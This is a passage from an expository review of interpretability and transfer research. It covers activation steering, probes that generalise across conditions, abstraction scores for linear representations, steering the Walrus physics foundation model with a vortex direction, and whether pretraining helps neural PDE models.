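A concept direction can also come from a simple subtraction. The experimenter collects inputs that have the concept and inputs that lack it, averages the activations in each group, and takes the difference, **v** = **μ**₁ − **μ**₀. *Activation steering* means adding a multiple of this vector to the activations **h** while the network runs:

**h**′ = **h** + *c***v**

If **v** encodes clockwise rotation in a fluid simulator, a positive *c* should make the predicted fluid turn more clockwise and a negative *c* less clockwise. Any large enough push changes the output somehow, so a push along **v** has to produce this specific change, and an equally strong push in a random direction shouldn't.

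Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the difference of means with directions adjusted to separate the two groups more cleanly. They studied truthfulness and sentiment in three language models, and set the strength of each push so that all directions disturbed predictions on unrelated sentences equally. In all six combinations of model and concept, the direction that detected the concept best was not the one that steered best. The best steering directions were closer to the plain difference of means. A good detector gives little weight to directions along which members of the same group differ widely, but the network may rely on those directions. A probe's weights are therefore a poor default for steering, and if steering with them has little effect, that doesn't show that the network ignores the concept.

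When steering works, the direction helps produce the output, but it may not encode the concept the experimenter had in mind. For example, *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) points out that steering a language model towards reflection can make its answers more accurate, although the direction encodes reflection, not correctness. Side effects are also hard to avoid because, as *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) explains, when several features share directions, pushing along one feature's direction disturbs the others.

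The same push can also affect some inputs much more than others. When Sadeghi and Becker steered their models towards "unknown" on factual questions, the models said "I don't know" 18 to 44 percentage points more often on questions where their wrong answers varied between attempts, but only 2 to 5 points more often where they kept giving the same wrong answer. An experimenter who tested only the second group of questions might have concluded that the direction did almost nothing.

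Steering also doesn't show that the network depends on the direction. To test that, researchers remove the component of the network's activations along it and check whether performance falls. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) treats the two kinds of evidence separately, and adds that successful steering along one direction does not show how many dimensions the network uses for the variable. If it uses several, removing one may change little, so researchers should train a new probe after the removal to see whether the variable is still readable.

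### Testing in a condition the probe has not seen

A variable can pass any of these tests without being abstract. A probe for rotation may work in both water and smoke only because it combines the pattern the network uses for rotation in water with a different one it uses for rotation in smoke. Neuroscientists have developed a stricter test, in which they train the probe in one condition and test it in another.

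In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) recorded neurons in two monkeys during a task with four images. For each image, the monkey had to release a button or keep holding it, and correct responses to two of the images earned a reward. After 50 to 70 trials, the rules switched without warning to a second set. The researchers called the set of rules in force the context. It was never visible, so the monkeys had to infer it.

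Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, which can be divided into two equal groups in 35 ways. If the brain represented each condition by an unrelated random pattern, a linear probe could still learn any of these divisions given enough neurons, including meaningless ones, because random points in a high-dimensional space are easy to separate. A probe that told the contexts apart would therefore not show that the conditions within a context had anything in common. But if the patterns were random, a probe trained to tell the contexts apart on rewarded images alone would perform at chance on the unrewarded ones.

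This happened in one part of the prefrontal cortex. Just before an image appeared, probes for the context generalised to new conditions. In the second or so after it appeared, a probe trained on all conditions identified the context about 90% of the time, but probes tested on new conditions were at chance. The context was still readable, but it was no longer in an abstract form.

Bernardi and colleagues found the same difference in an artificial network. They trained it to classify handwritten digits from 1 to 8 as odd or even and as above 4 or not. In the last hidden layer, probes could learn almost perfectly all 35 ways of dividing the digits into two groups of four. Only the odd-even and large-small divisions generalised to digits that the probe hadn't been trained on.

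Ordinary probes can also miss the effects of learning. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, the accuracy of ordinary probes for shape did not change as the animals learned a task, but probes trained on one set of images and tested on another became more accurate.

Evidence that the abstract form matters for behaviour is weaker. Bernardi and colleagues report that generalisation to new conditions was 7 to 11 percentage points lower on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, while ordinary probe accuracy did not fall significantly. But ordinary accuracy fell by an estimated 5 to 7 points, nearly as much as generalisation did in two of the three brain areas, and those measurements were much noisier.

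### One direction in two contexts

According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, networks encode high-level concepts as directions in activation space, and the direction for a concept stays the same when other features of the input change. In the classic example, the vector from "queen" to "king" is roughly parallel to the vector from "woman" to "man". Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, measure how close a network comes to this. Their setting has two concepts with two values each, shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue). Let **u**_red be the average representation of red squares minus that of red circles, and **u**_blue the same difference for blue shapes. The *abstraction score* for shape is the cosine of the angle between them:

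α = (**u**_red · **u**_blue) / (‖**u**_red‖ ‖**u**_blue‖)

For example, if **u**_red is (2, 0) and **u**_blue is (1, √3), both vectors have length 2 and their dot product is 2, so α = 2 / (2 × 2) = 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way, as the hypothesis requires, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

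The score predicts how well a probe trained on red shapes will work on blue ones. If its readings for each blue shape follow a bell curve, then

error ≈ Φ(−(‖**u**‖ / 2σ) × α),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*, **u** is the shape vector for blue, and σ is the spread of the readings among blue shapes of one kind. Suppose ‖**u**‖ / 2σ is 2, so that the shapes are well separated:

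| α | Calculation | Error on blue shapes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Φ(−2) | 2% |
| 0.5 | Φ(−1) | 16% |
| 0 | Φ(0) | 50% |
| −0.5 | Φ(1) | 84% |

Probes sometimes score below chance. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization* describes a task in which people pursued prey on a screen. A probe trained to tell from brain activity whether the person was on the left or right scored 0.73 when tested on the position of the prey they had chosen, but 0.32 for the prey they had not chosen. The second score is reliably below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the direction that distinguished left from right had reversed for the prey they had not chosen.

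Yang and colleagues' formula assumes that the experimenter moves the probe's threshold to the midpoint between the average activations for blue squares and blue circles, which requires some information about blue shapes. Without this adjustment, a probe with α = 1 could still classify every blue shape as a square, because colour had shifted all the activations to one side of the threshold.

### Which training data produce a shared direction

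Yang and colleagues also worked out what score a network ends up with. They divide the effect of shape on the input into a part that is the same for both colours and a part that reverses when the colour changes. The ratio ν_x is the squared size of the reversing part divided by the squared size of the shared part, and ν_y is the same ratio for the outputs that the network has to learn. For a network with one hidden layer and no non-linear step, they proved that training ends at

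α_final = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y)).

With ν_x = 0.5 and ν_y = 0.08, √(ν_xν_y) = √0.04 = 0.2, so α_final = 0.8 / 1.2 ≈ 0.67. The network's final score is therefore between that of the raw inputs (0.33) and that of the required outputs (0.85).

Training produces a reusable direction for a variable when the variable affects either the input or the correct output in the same way across contexts. Since the formula multiplies the two ratios, α_final is 1 if either is zero. A network with a separate output for each concept has ν_y = 0. This fits the digit network, where the only two divisions that generalised were the two it was trained to output. If the answer is instead "yes" only for red squares and blue circles, the effect of shape on the answer reverses with colour. The more the training task resembles this one, the further α_final falls towards −1.

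Suppose a network learns to forecast both share prices and river levels, and the variable is whether the series is calm or turbulent. If turbulence looks similar in both series, ν_x is small. If turbulence requires similar changes to both forecasts, such as a wider range of likely values, ν_y is small. Either a small ν_x or a small ν_y would favour a single direction for turbulence.

Adding layers moves the final score closer to that of the outputs. In the example above, four hidden layers would give 0.79 instead of 0.67, and the limit is 0.85. Depth raises the score only because the outputs are more consistent than the inputs, and would lower it if they were less consistent. The initial weights affect how α changes during training but not its final value. If they are very small, α can stay near 1 for a long time before it settles, so the result may depend on when training stops. Small image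 networks trained on red and blue cubes and spheres matched the direction of both predictions. Deeper networks had higher final scores, and networks with smaller initial weights had higher peaks.

Yang and colleagues proved that, in very wide networks, two families of non-linear steps never move α further from zero and generally move it closer. With ReLU, a common step that replaces negative numbers with zero, the inputs also matter more than the outputs, and perfectly consistent outputs guarantee a score of 1 only if ν_x is at most 1.

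Yang and colleagues checked this weakening in two large pretrained networks by replacing the non-linear step in one block with a step that leaves its input unchanged. In DINOv3, an image network from Meta, the score for shape rose or stayed the same in every layer. In Gemma 4, an open language model from Google, they studied 18 translation directions, such as English to Spanish, with 80 word pairs each. The average cosine between the difference vectors of the pairs rose from 0.207 to 0.242, and the accuracy of probes on new word pairs rose from 94.4% to 95.3%. Probes can be this accurate with a cosine near 0.2 because single word pairs are much noisier than the averages in the definition of α. These effects are small and support only the claim about non-linear steps. Yang and colleagues did not test the formula for α_final on either network, and ν_x and ν_y are unknown for the data that trained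 them.

The exact results depend on the strong assumptions that there are two concepts with two values each, that all four combinations are equally common, and that the concepts' effects on inputs and outputs are at right angles to one another. They also require the output layer to always be the best possible one for the current representation. In simulations without this last assumption, the score differed from the prediction early in training but came close to it later.

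The most important limit for transfer is that the network trains on both contexts, and only the probe is trained without blue shapes. The theory can therefore predict whether stock prices and river levels will share a direction in a network that learns both, but not whether a network trained on prices alone already has a direction that would work for river levels. The score also measures whether a direction can be read in both contexts, not whether the network uses it in both. To test whether the network uses it, an experimenter can take the direction from one context and steer with it in the other, as researchers have done with a fluid simulator.

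## Does a direction for rotation found in one fluid act in other systems?

In *Physics Steering*, Fear, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues (2025) took a direction for vortices from simulations of one kind of fluid and used it to steer the network in three other systems, including a chemical reaction in which no fluid moves. This is the most direct test so far of whether a network uses one variable for rotation across different kinds of physics, though the results leave some doubt about whether the variable is rotation.

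### Walrus and its training data

The network is Walrus, a foundation model for physics from Polymathic AI, a research collaboration within the Simons Foundation. It takes several successive snapshots of a simulated system and predicts the next one. Its predictions can be fed back as input, so it can continue a simulation for many steps. *Sparse probes and murky physics*, an independent study by Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026), describes Walrus as a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with 1.3 billion weights and 40 successive blocks, pretrained on nineteen physical scenarios. Walrus represents every two-dimensional system on a grid of about 32 by 32 positions, with a list of activations at each position.

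Most of the training data came from a collection called The Well. Ohana, McCabe and colleagues (2024), in *The Well*, describe 16 datasets with 15 terabytes of simulations, from sound waves in mazes to exploding stars. Four of the datasets matter here:

| System | What happens in it | Recorded quantities | Simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shear flow | Layers of fluid slide past each other | Velocity, pressure, a dye-like tracer | 1,120 |
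| Rayleigh-Bénard convection | Fluid heated from below rises, cools and sinks | Velocity, pressure, buoyancy | 1,750 |
| Euler equations | Shock waves cross a compressible gas without friction | Momentum, pressure, density, energy | 10,000 |
| Gray-Scott reaction | Two chemicals react and spread | Two concentrations | 1,200 |

### A direction for vortices

Vorticity is the local rotation ω from the first section, or how fast a tiny paddle wheel would spin if the fluid carried it along. A vortex is a larger region where fluid circulates around a centre, as in a whirlpool. A flow can have vorticity without a vortex, such as when one layer of fluid slides smoothly past another and would turn a paddle wheel between them. Fear and colleagues compared flows that had vortices with smooth ones, so the direction they call "vorticity" is a direction for vortices.

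They built and used it in three steps:

1. Run Walrus on shear flows with vortices and on smooth ones, and take the difference between the two groups' average activations after the last processing block.
2. Average this difference over all positions on the grid. This discards where the vortices were and leaves a single list of numbers, **Δ**.
3. While Walrus predicts another simulation, add α times **Δ** to the activations **h** at every position, then restore their original length:

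**h**′ = ‖**h**‖ × (**h** + α**Δ**) / ‖**h** + α**Δ**‖

As an invented example, suppose **h** is (4, 3), with length 5, and α**Δ** is (2, 5). The sum is (6, 8), with length 10, so the last step halves it to (3, 4). The rescaling keeps the activations at a normal size, but a larger α leaves less of the original **h**. In some experiments, Fear and colleagues skipped step 2 and added the difference position by position.

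The two groups of shear flows may differ in more than vortices. Together they cover all 28 combinations of two settings in The Well: the Reynolds number, which is high when friction within the fluid is weak, and the Schmidt number, which determines how quickly the tracer spreads. At a Reynolds number of 50,000, six combinations are in the vortical group and one is in the smooth group. Their listed settings differ only in the Schmidt number, which can't determine whether vortices form because the tracer doesn't affect the fluid's motion. The flows must also differ in something else, such as their starting conditions, which vary in the number and width of the layers. Averaging over 18 vortical and 10 smooth combinations should remove some of these differences, but perhaps not all.

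Fear and colleagues found two more directions by subtraction. For diffusion, they compared two flows with the same viscosity but a 50-fold difference in how fast the tracer spread. For speed, they used the ten smooth settings twice, once with every frame and once with every second frame, so that everything appeared to move twice as fast.

### Steering within shear flow

All three directions worked in shear flow. Adding the vortex direction produced vortices in smooth flows, and subtracting it suppressed existing ones. The diffusion direction increased or decreased the spread of the tracer, and the speed direction sped up or slowed down the simulation. At least some of the steered flows had the same Reynolds and Schmidt numbers as flows used to compute the averages, so these results don't test the directions on new settings.

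The effect of the vortex direction depended on whether Fear and colleagues had averaged over space. Without averaging, a push of α = 0.2 created a large, intricate vortex in a smooth flow, with matching changes in pressure and velocity. A push of −0.2 inverted the pressure changes, when it should have made the flow smoother and the pressure more even. The inverted pressure can't come from a vortex that turns the other way, because the pressure at the centre of a vortex is low whichever way it turns. Fear and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't fit a variable that positive steering increases and negative steering decreases.

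A likely explanation is that the difference, when it keeps its spatial detail, contains something like a picture of an average vortex. After the last processing block, Walrus only converts its activations back into physical quantities, so adding or subtracting this picture there would produce mirrored fields without involving any variable for rotation.

Averaging removed the problem. The negative push left a natural-looking smooth flow, and the positive push produced a vortex, though a smaller and less well-formed one, even at α = 0.7. The averaged push is also better evidence for a concept because it is the same at every position, so it can't contain the spatial pattern of a vortex. The shape and position of any new vortex must come from how Walrus processes the particular flow.

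Another problem was that strong pushes completely distorted the pressure and vertical velocity. The further a smooth flow was from forming vortices by itself, the larger α had to be, and these fields were already distorted by the time a vortex appeared, if one did. Flows already close to forming vortices needed only a small push, and their fields still looked reasonable. The direction may therefore be better at moving a flow into a nearby state than at adding rotation to any flow.

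### Convection, shock waves and a chemical reaction

Fear and colleagues then applied directions from shear flow to the other systems, with α at 0.1 and −0.1.

In Rayleigh-Bénard convection, adding the averaged vortex direction made convection patterns appear earlier and grow larger, and subtracting it weakened them. Pressure changed much more than buoyancy. When the direction kept its spatial detail, adding and subtracting it both increased convection, and the zones of high and low pressure swapped places between the two cases.

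In the compressible gas, pushing along the averaged vortex direction increased the number and size of rotating features, especially along the shock fronts, where real vortices would be expected. Pushing the opposite way reduced them. The speed direction moved the shock fronts further ahead or held them back, as it should, but it also created rotating features on both sides of one front.

The most surprising result came from the Gray-Scott reaction, in which chemicals form small moving spots called gliders at certain reaction rates. Adding the vortex direction turned the gliders into spirals. The data for this system contain only two concentrations and no velocities, so there is no fluid in which a vortex could form.

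Fear and colleagues interpret this as evidence that Walrus may have learned an abstract representation of "rotation" or "spiralling" not tied to any one physical system. Besides the spirals, they note that steering changes all the recorded quantities in ways that seem consistent with one another, and that its effects tend to appear in physically sensible places, such as along shock fronts. They call their evidence early and say the physical realism of steered simulations is an open problem. A realistic result is also hard to define when steering is meant to add a feature that should not naturally be there.

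The diffusion direction allows one consistency check that doesn't require any such definition. In shear flow, the fluid carries the tracer without being affected by it, so changing how quickly the tracer spreads should leave velocity and pressure unchanged. If steering along the diffusion direction also changes velocity and pressure, as the remark about all quantities suggests, the direction represents more than diffusion.

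### Pictures without a control

Fear and colleagues judged these effects mainly from images of the simulations. They report no numerical measure of rotation and no comparison with random directions. The missing comparison matters most for the gliders, because almost any perturbation might change one delicate pattern into another.

Random directions can have consistent effects. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a language model was steered towards or away from social events in its stories. A random direction lowered the rate of these events by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 points at twice that strength. The intended direction still had a much larger effect. At the lower strength, pushing one way along it gave a rate 23.7 points above the random direction's, and pushing the other way gave a rate 17.8 points below. A single random direction could be unusual by chance,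 so *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compares each steering direction with five random ones of the same length. The same could be done in Walrus by adding random lists of numbers at every position and counting the spirals.

In convection and in the gas, positive and negative pushes had opposite effects on rotation. This partly makes up for the missing control, because a random disturbance would be unlikely to increase rotation when applied in one direction and reduce it when reversed. But for the chemical reaction, Fear and colleagues describe only the effect of the positive push.

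Opposite effects also don't show which variable the direction encodes. Convection would also start earlier and grow larger if the push simply made the simulation run faster. Vortices in a shear flow take time to develop, so the vortex direction could partly encode how far a flow has progressed. The speed direction created rotating features in the gas, which fits this explanation too. Applying the speed direction to convection would help distinguish rotation from progress, but Fear and colleagues report transferring it only to the gas.

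Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, steered networks that generate videos of a rolling ball. They measured how often the ball reversed direction, and included a negative control. The ball rolls either left or right, so the effect of steering can be counted without relying on anyone's impression of what looks physical.

### One direction or many

Fear and colleagues conclude that Walrus represents core physical concepts strongly and linearly. But a network can respond to steering along one direction and still spread the variable over many, as at least one video network does. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026), a probe read the angle of motion from the network's activations. Its readings were on average 83 degrees from the intended angle before steering, still more than 50 degrees off after steering with one to five directions,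 and 12 degrees off with about 20.

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald looked for rotation in Walrus without choosing a direction in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations using a few features from a long list, on the middle block. They compared its 22,528 features with enstrophy, the squared vorticity added up over the whole fluid. In one shear flow, the best feature had a rank correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy. But about 10% of all features exceeded 0.30, the level they used to rule out chance. Some features responded to similar regions in two different flows at an early time step, but the regions stopped matching as the flows developed.

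Rosenfeld and Sonnewald therefore urge caution about claims that such networks have learned the underlying physics. Their results make a single, stable feature for rotation less likely, but they don't contradict the steering results. The researchers studied a different block, and they acknowledge that the autoencoder may have caused some of the instability. Enstrophy is also a poor measure of vortices, because a smooth shear flow has high enstrophy even without them. In an unforced two-dimensional flow like this one, friction steadily reduces enstrophy even while vortices form, so a feature that only tracks time could correlate with enstrophy.

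### Systems that Walrus had already seen

Walrus was almost certainly trained on all three target systems, although none of them was used to find the vortex direction. Fear and colleagues describe Walrus as pretrained on The Well, which contains all three. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald confirm that shear flow was in the training data.

If the target systems were also in the training data, the experiment is evidence that the network shares a representation across systems it learned together, not that a concept learned from fluids transfers to an unseen domain. Yang and colleagues' theory of shared directions has the same limit. Walrus also receives all these systems in the same form, as quantities on a grid that change over time. Moving from fluids to chemistry is therefore near transfer in terms of data form, even though the subject changes greatly.

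The gliders are a particularly weak test of novelty. The Gray-Scott data in The Well contain 200 simulations of each of six patterns, including spirals. Two rates determine the pattern: the feed rate *f*, at which one chemical enters, and the kill rate *k*, which controls how quickly the other disappears. Gliders have *f* = 0.014 and *k* = 0.054, while spirals have *f* = 0.018 and *k* = 0.051. The next closest pattern, a maze, is about three times as far from gliders in these two rates. Spirals may therefore be the pattern that Walrus is most likely to produce when something disturbs its representation of gliders, although patterns with similar rates may not have similar activations.

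Researchers could address this by pretraining a version of Walrus without the spiral simulations and checking whether the vortex direction still turned gliders into spirals. They could also steer the other four patterns. If mazes and spots turned into spirals as well, the closeness of gliders and spirals would no longer explain the result.

### Rotation or a spiral shape

A direction that works in every system could still encode a visual shape rather than rotation. In a shear flow, vortices wind the tracer into spirals, so vortical flows differ from smooth ones in both motion and appearance. When fluids and chemicals are shown on the same grid, a network could learn "curved bands around a centre" as a visual pattern and use it for both. This representation would still be shared across systems, but it would be closer to a surface statistic than to the abstract variable of rotation.

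For convection and the gas, the predicted velocities could help to settle the question (in the gas, velocity is momentum divided by density). The images of these two transfers show only pressure, buoyancy and density. A standard measure of swirling compares local rotation with local stretching:

*W* = ω² − (∂u/∂x − ∂v/∂y)² − (∂v/∂x + ∂u/∂y)²

In a smooth shear flow, where *u* = *cy* and *v* = 0, the vorticity is −*c* and *W* = *c*² − 0 − *c*² = 0. In fluid that turns like a solid wheel, with *u* = −*cy* and *v* = *cx*, the vorticity is 2*c* and *W* = 4*c*². A direction for rotation should increase the area where *W* is clearly positive by more than random directions of the same length do. If the density formed spirals while *W* stayed the same, the direction would be changing how the density looks without changing how the fluid moves.

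The chemical reaction has no velocity, so an experimenter could instead test the steered predictions against the reaction's equations, by estimating the rates *f* and *k* from the predictions and checking how well the equations then fit. A good fit with rates close to those of real spirals would mean that steering had moved Walrus's predictions to another state of the same reaction. If no rates fitted, the predictions would show spirals that the reaction can't produce.

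A further test would separate motion from shape. One simulation would contain a round patch of turning fluid with the tracer spread evenly, so that the fluid rotates but no spiral is visible. The other would contain still fluid with the tracer arranged in a spiral. The experimenter would then measure how far the activations for each simulation lie along the vortex direction. They should lie farther along it for the first simulation if the direction represents rotation, and for the second if it represents spiral shapes.

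## Does training on one kind of physics help with another?

Fear and colleagues' steering experiments suggest that Walrus may share a representation between systems it learned together. It would be more useful if a network trained on some equations needed less data to learn a new one, as developers of physics foundation models hope. Their hope is reasonable because many PDEs combine the same few terms.

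### Terms that many equations share

Let *u* be a quantity such as temperature or concentration at position *x* and time *t*. Three terms are especially common:

- advection, ∂u/∂t = −c ∂u/∂x, carries *u* along at speed *c*;
- diffusion, ∂u/∂t = ν ∂²u/∂x², spreads *u* out, faster if ν is larger;
- reaction, ∂u/∂t = R(u), changes *u* at each point at a rate that depends only on its value there.

On a grid, each term becomes a simple calculation. Diffusion moves every value towards the average of its neighbours, so a 4 between a 1 and a 3 falls towards 2. Advection replaces each value with one from slightly upstream. Reaction applies the same function at every point. A network that has learned to predict heat by comparing each point with its neighbours could do the same for a spreading chemical, and would then only have to learn the reaction. Medvedev, Armbruster and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed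 Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models for Partial Differential Equations*, similarly argue that shared structures such as diffusion and advection let knowledge of some phenomena transfer to others.

However, the data don't show the terms separately. A network learns to predict each snapshot from the one before, and the change between them combines the effects of all the terms. That change also depends on the coefficients and the time between snapshots. So a network can become accurate without separating diffusion from advection, and what it has learned may be useless for an equation that combines them differently.

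### Four equations as preparation for a fifth

Farazpay and Bora (2026), in *When Known Physics Helps Neural PDE Models*, tested this with five equations in one dimension:

| Equation | ∂u/∂t equals | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | ν ∂²u/∂x² | Heat spreading along a rod |
| Advection-diffusion | −c ∂u/∂x + ν ∂²u/∂x² | Dye that drifts and spreads |
| Burgers | −u ∂u/∂x + ν ∂²u/∂x² | A simplified fluid |
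| Korteweg-de Vries (KdV) | −u ∂u/∂x − δ ∂³u/∂x³ | Waves in shallow water |
| Allen-Cahn | ε ∂²u/∂x² + u − u³ | A material separating into two phases |

In the Burgers equation, *u* is both the quantity carried and the speed at which it moves. Taller parts of a wave therefore move faster and catch up with the parts ahead, so the front gets steeper until diffusion stops the steepening.

Farazpay and Bora chose one equation as the target, pretrained a small network on the other four, and fine-tuned it on up to 16 simulations of the target. They also pretrained the same network on three kinds of artificial data:

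- a random smooth map, which is a fixed rule without physical meaning that turns each smooth curve into another;
- smooth curves paired with unrelated smooth curves;
- white noise paired with unrelated white noise.

The table gives the errors after fine-tuning on 16 simulations, as a fraction of the size of the correct answer. A network that always predicted zero would have an error of 1.

| Pretraining | Burgers | KdV | Allen-Cahn |
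|---|---|---|---|
| None (from scratch) | 0.094 | 0.427 | 0.055 |
| The other four equations | 0.186 | 0.473 | 0.185 |
| Random smooth map | 0.088 | 0.428 | 0.048 |
| Unrelated smooth curves | 0.79 | 0.797 | 1.184 |
| White noise | 0.95 | 0.994 | 1.370 |

Pretraining on related equations about doubled the error for Burgers and more than tripled it for Allen-Cahn. The Burgers result is the most surprising, because both of its terms occur in the pretraining equations. KdV has the same steepening term, and the heat equation has the same diffusion term. Missing terms don't predict the harm either. Pretraining harmed Allen-Cahn most and KdV least, though both have a term that none of their pretraining equations contain (the reaction term in Allen-Cahn and the third derivative in KdV). All five equations had the same time between snapshots, so a mismatch in time scale can't be the cause.

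With only one target simulation, related pretraining did lower the KdV error, from 0.632 to 0.525, but the advantage had reversed by four simulations. For Burgers, the difference with one simulation was within the uncertainty, and pretraining did harm with two or more. Tripling the length of fine-tuning left the Burgers error at 0.186. But Farazpay and Bora describe only one learning-rate schedule, and a different one might suit a pretrained network better.

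If noise pretraining had been the only control, related pretraining would have appeared to help enormously, because pretraining on noise ruined accuracy here. A network trained on outputs unrelated to its inputs does best by ignoring the inputs, and 16 simulations were apparently not enough to undo that. Yu and Guth, by contrast, found that pretraining on noise helped a network memorise labels faster.

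Farazpay and Bora suggest that transfer depends on "basin compatibility", meaning whether pretraining leaves the weights where fine-tuning can easily reach good weights for the target. They present this as plausible rather than established. They infer compatibility from the success of fine-tuning, so the idea adds little to that result until someone measures compatibility before fine-tuning.

Pretraining may do more harm when the input determines less of the output. This would also explain the ranking of sources, although nobody has tested it. Pretraining was harmless with the random smooth map, where the input completely determines the output, and very harmful with the noise data, where the input gives no information about the output. The four equations fall in between, because a single snapshot doesn't reveal which equation produced it. For example, the same bump should sink in place under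 the heat equation but also drift under advection-diffusion. Farazpay and Bora mention no label that identifies the equation, and without one, a network trained on all four would learn a compromise that is right for none of them. Giving the network several successive snapshots would remove most of this ambiguity.

Another of their experiments suggests a problem besides ambiguity. Instead of fine-tuning a network, they gave it example simulations of the target, which do show how the target behaves. Its error hardly fell as they added examples, and a network trained from scratch on just two simulations did better. They suspect that a network pretrained on only four equations learns to reproduce those four.

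When Farazpay and Bora penalised predictions that violated the target's own equation, the error for Burgers, KdV and Allen-Cahn was 1.9 to 3.4 times lower than with the best general-purpose alternative, even with plenty of data. These experiments used fixed coefficients, so the numbers aren't comparable with those in the table. But they show that information about an equation's terms can help a network, even though the network apparently didn't get that information from simulations of related equations.

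### Five foundation models on eight equations

Results from small networks trained on one-dimensional systems may not apply to foundation models. Chu and colleagues tested five foundation-model architectures on eight two-dimensional systems, including reacting chemicals, turbulent fluids and waves. They made 60,000 measurements by combining these with three mixtures of training data, 25 test conditions, four versions of each network and five ways of scoring the predictions.

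The gain from pretraining, meaning the share of the error of a model trained from scratch that pretraining removes, averaged −2.3% over the 40 pairings of architecture and system. Poseidon, one of the five architectures, had a gain of −199% on Fisher-KPP, a reaction-diffusion equation for a growing and spreading population, so pretraining tripled its error. Without that pairing, the average would be about +2.7%. The same pretrained Poseidon had a gain of 38% on a freely decaying turbulent fluid, so the effects were large in both directions. MPP, another of the architectures, accounted for six of the 15 cases of negative transfer, in which pretraining increased the error.

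The Poseidon failure must have come from the 22 conditions that fine-tuning had not covered. In the conditions it had covered, the pretrained network was slightly more accurate than the one trained from scratch, with an error of 0.012 instead of 0.015 on the first predicted frame. On a benchmark limited to those familiar conditions, pretraining would have appeared to help slightly.

A similar pattern appears across architectures. Chu and colleagues divided each network's error in unfamiliar conditions by its error in familiar ones. When the time scale was unfamiliar, this ratio averaged 3.2 for networks trained from scratch, 4.2 for small pretrained networks and 6.3 for large ones. Pretrained and larger networks often did better in familiar conditions, so their higher ratios don't necessarily mean higher error on new time scales, but they do mean that much of the improvement did not extend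 to them.

Chu and colleagues changed the time scale by skipping frames. They trained on every second, third or fourth frame of a simulation, and also tested on every frame and every fifth frame. In the hardest combinations, errors rose to roughly 7 to 8 times those in familiar conditions, though the median increase was 1.9 times. For waves, errors were about nine times higher at both new time scales, even though consecutive frames differ less when every frame is used.

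Skipping frames doesn't change the equation, and the five frames each network received could be used to calculate how fast the system was changing. A network that had learned the equation separately from the time step should have performed better. Networks trained from scratch failed too, so the weakness didn't come from pretraining, though pretraining failed to fix it.

### New reactions with the same diffusion

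Pretraining worked much better when the equations had the same overall form. Si and Yan (2026), in *RD-JEPA*, pretrained a network on five reaction-diffusion systems and adapted it to three others. In all eight, two quantities diffuse and react:

∂**u**/∂t = D∇²**u** + R(**u**)

Here **u** contains both quantities, D sets how fast each one spreads, and ∇² is the two-dimensional version of the second derivative. Only the reaction R differs in form between systems, and the pretraining data contained none of the three target reactions.

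The network receives four successive frames, and in pretraining it learned to predict a representation of a later frame rather than the frame itself. Part of the network subtracts the activation at each position from the average activation of the neighbouring positions, while another part updates each position separately. The architecture therefore already separates something like diffusion from something like reaction, though it operates on activations rather than concentrations.

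For each target, Si and Yan kept the part that encodes the four frames fixed and trained the rest on one, five or ten simulations. They compared the result with five other kinds of network trained from scratch on the same simulations:

| Target | Simulations | Error, pretrained | Error, best of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambda-Omega | 1 | 12.2% | 19.2% |
| Lambda-Omega | 10 | 8.4% | 8.5% |
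| Barkley | 1 | 10.5% | 22.0% |
| Barkley | 10 | 5.2% | 11.1% |
| Oregonator | 1 | 11.4% | 26.0% |
| Oregonator | 10 | 4.1% | 13.4% |

These differences combine the effects of pretraining and architecture. The better evidence for transfer is that the pretrained network outperformed the same architecture trained from scratch in all nine combinations of target and number of simulations.

That comparison still has weaknesses. Si and Yan pretrained only once and did no significance tests. The network trained from scratch also had to fit its encoder, sometimes to a single simulation. The pretrained network had fewer weights to adjust, which made it less prone to overfitting. Testing a network with a fixed random encoder would show how much of the advantage comes from having fewer weights to adjust.

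Si and Yan also tested the network with different boundary conditions. In all the pretraining data, whatever leaves the grid on one side re-enters on the other. They fine-tuned the network on Barkley simulations with three kinds of edge that don't wrap around, and it again had the lowest errors. One pretrained part still treated opposite edges as neighbours, so fine-tuning must have compensated for that error.

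### A simplified version of the target

The source can also be a cheap approximation of the target. Li and Xiao (2026), in *SimpFlow*, pretrained a network on potential flow, a classical model of a fluid without friction or rotation. The velocity **v** is the gradient of a function φ that satisfies

∇²φ = 0

outside the object, with no flow through its surface and undisturbed flow far away. The pressure then follows from the speed:

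C = 1 − |**v**|²

C is the pressure relative to the surroundings, in standard units, and |**v**| is the speed as a multiple of the incoming speed. If air accelerates to 1.3 times the incoming speed over the roof of a car, C = 1 − 1.69 = −0.69, and the negative value means suction. The model leaves out the turbulent wake behind the car.

Li and Xiao calculated such flows for about 9,000 car, aeroplane and ship shapes, pretrained a network on them, then fine-tuned it on 10 to 100 detailed simulations in each of five tasks. Its error was lower than that of the same network trained from scratch in all 24 combinations of task and amount of data, by an average of 15.5% to 29.8% depending on the task. The pretrained network needed an estimated 35% to 68% fewer detailed simulations, based on interpolation, to match the error that the from-scratch network reached with the most data for each task.

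This gain might come from the shapes rather than the physics. To check, Li and Xiao pretrained another network on the same shapes and output quantities but with an artificial rule for the flow. The rule uses only the nearest point of the surface and weakens the part of the incoming flow that points into it. Fluid never speeds up under this rule, so there is no suction. Pretraining on potential flow gave errors that were on average 20.7% lower than pretraining with the artificial rule. On one task, predicting the pressure on the surface of a car, for every amount of data tested, the artificial rule was worse than no pretraining.

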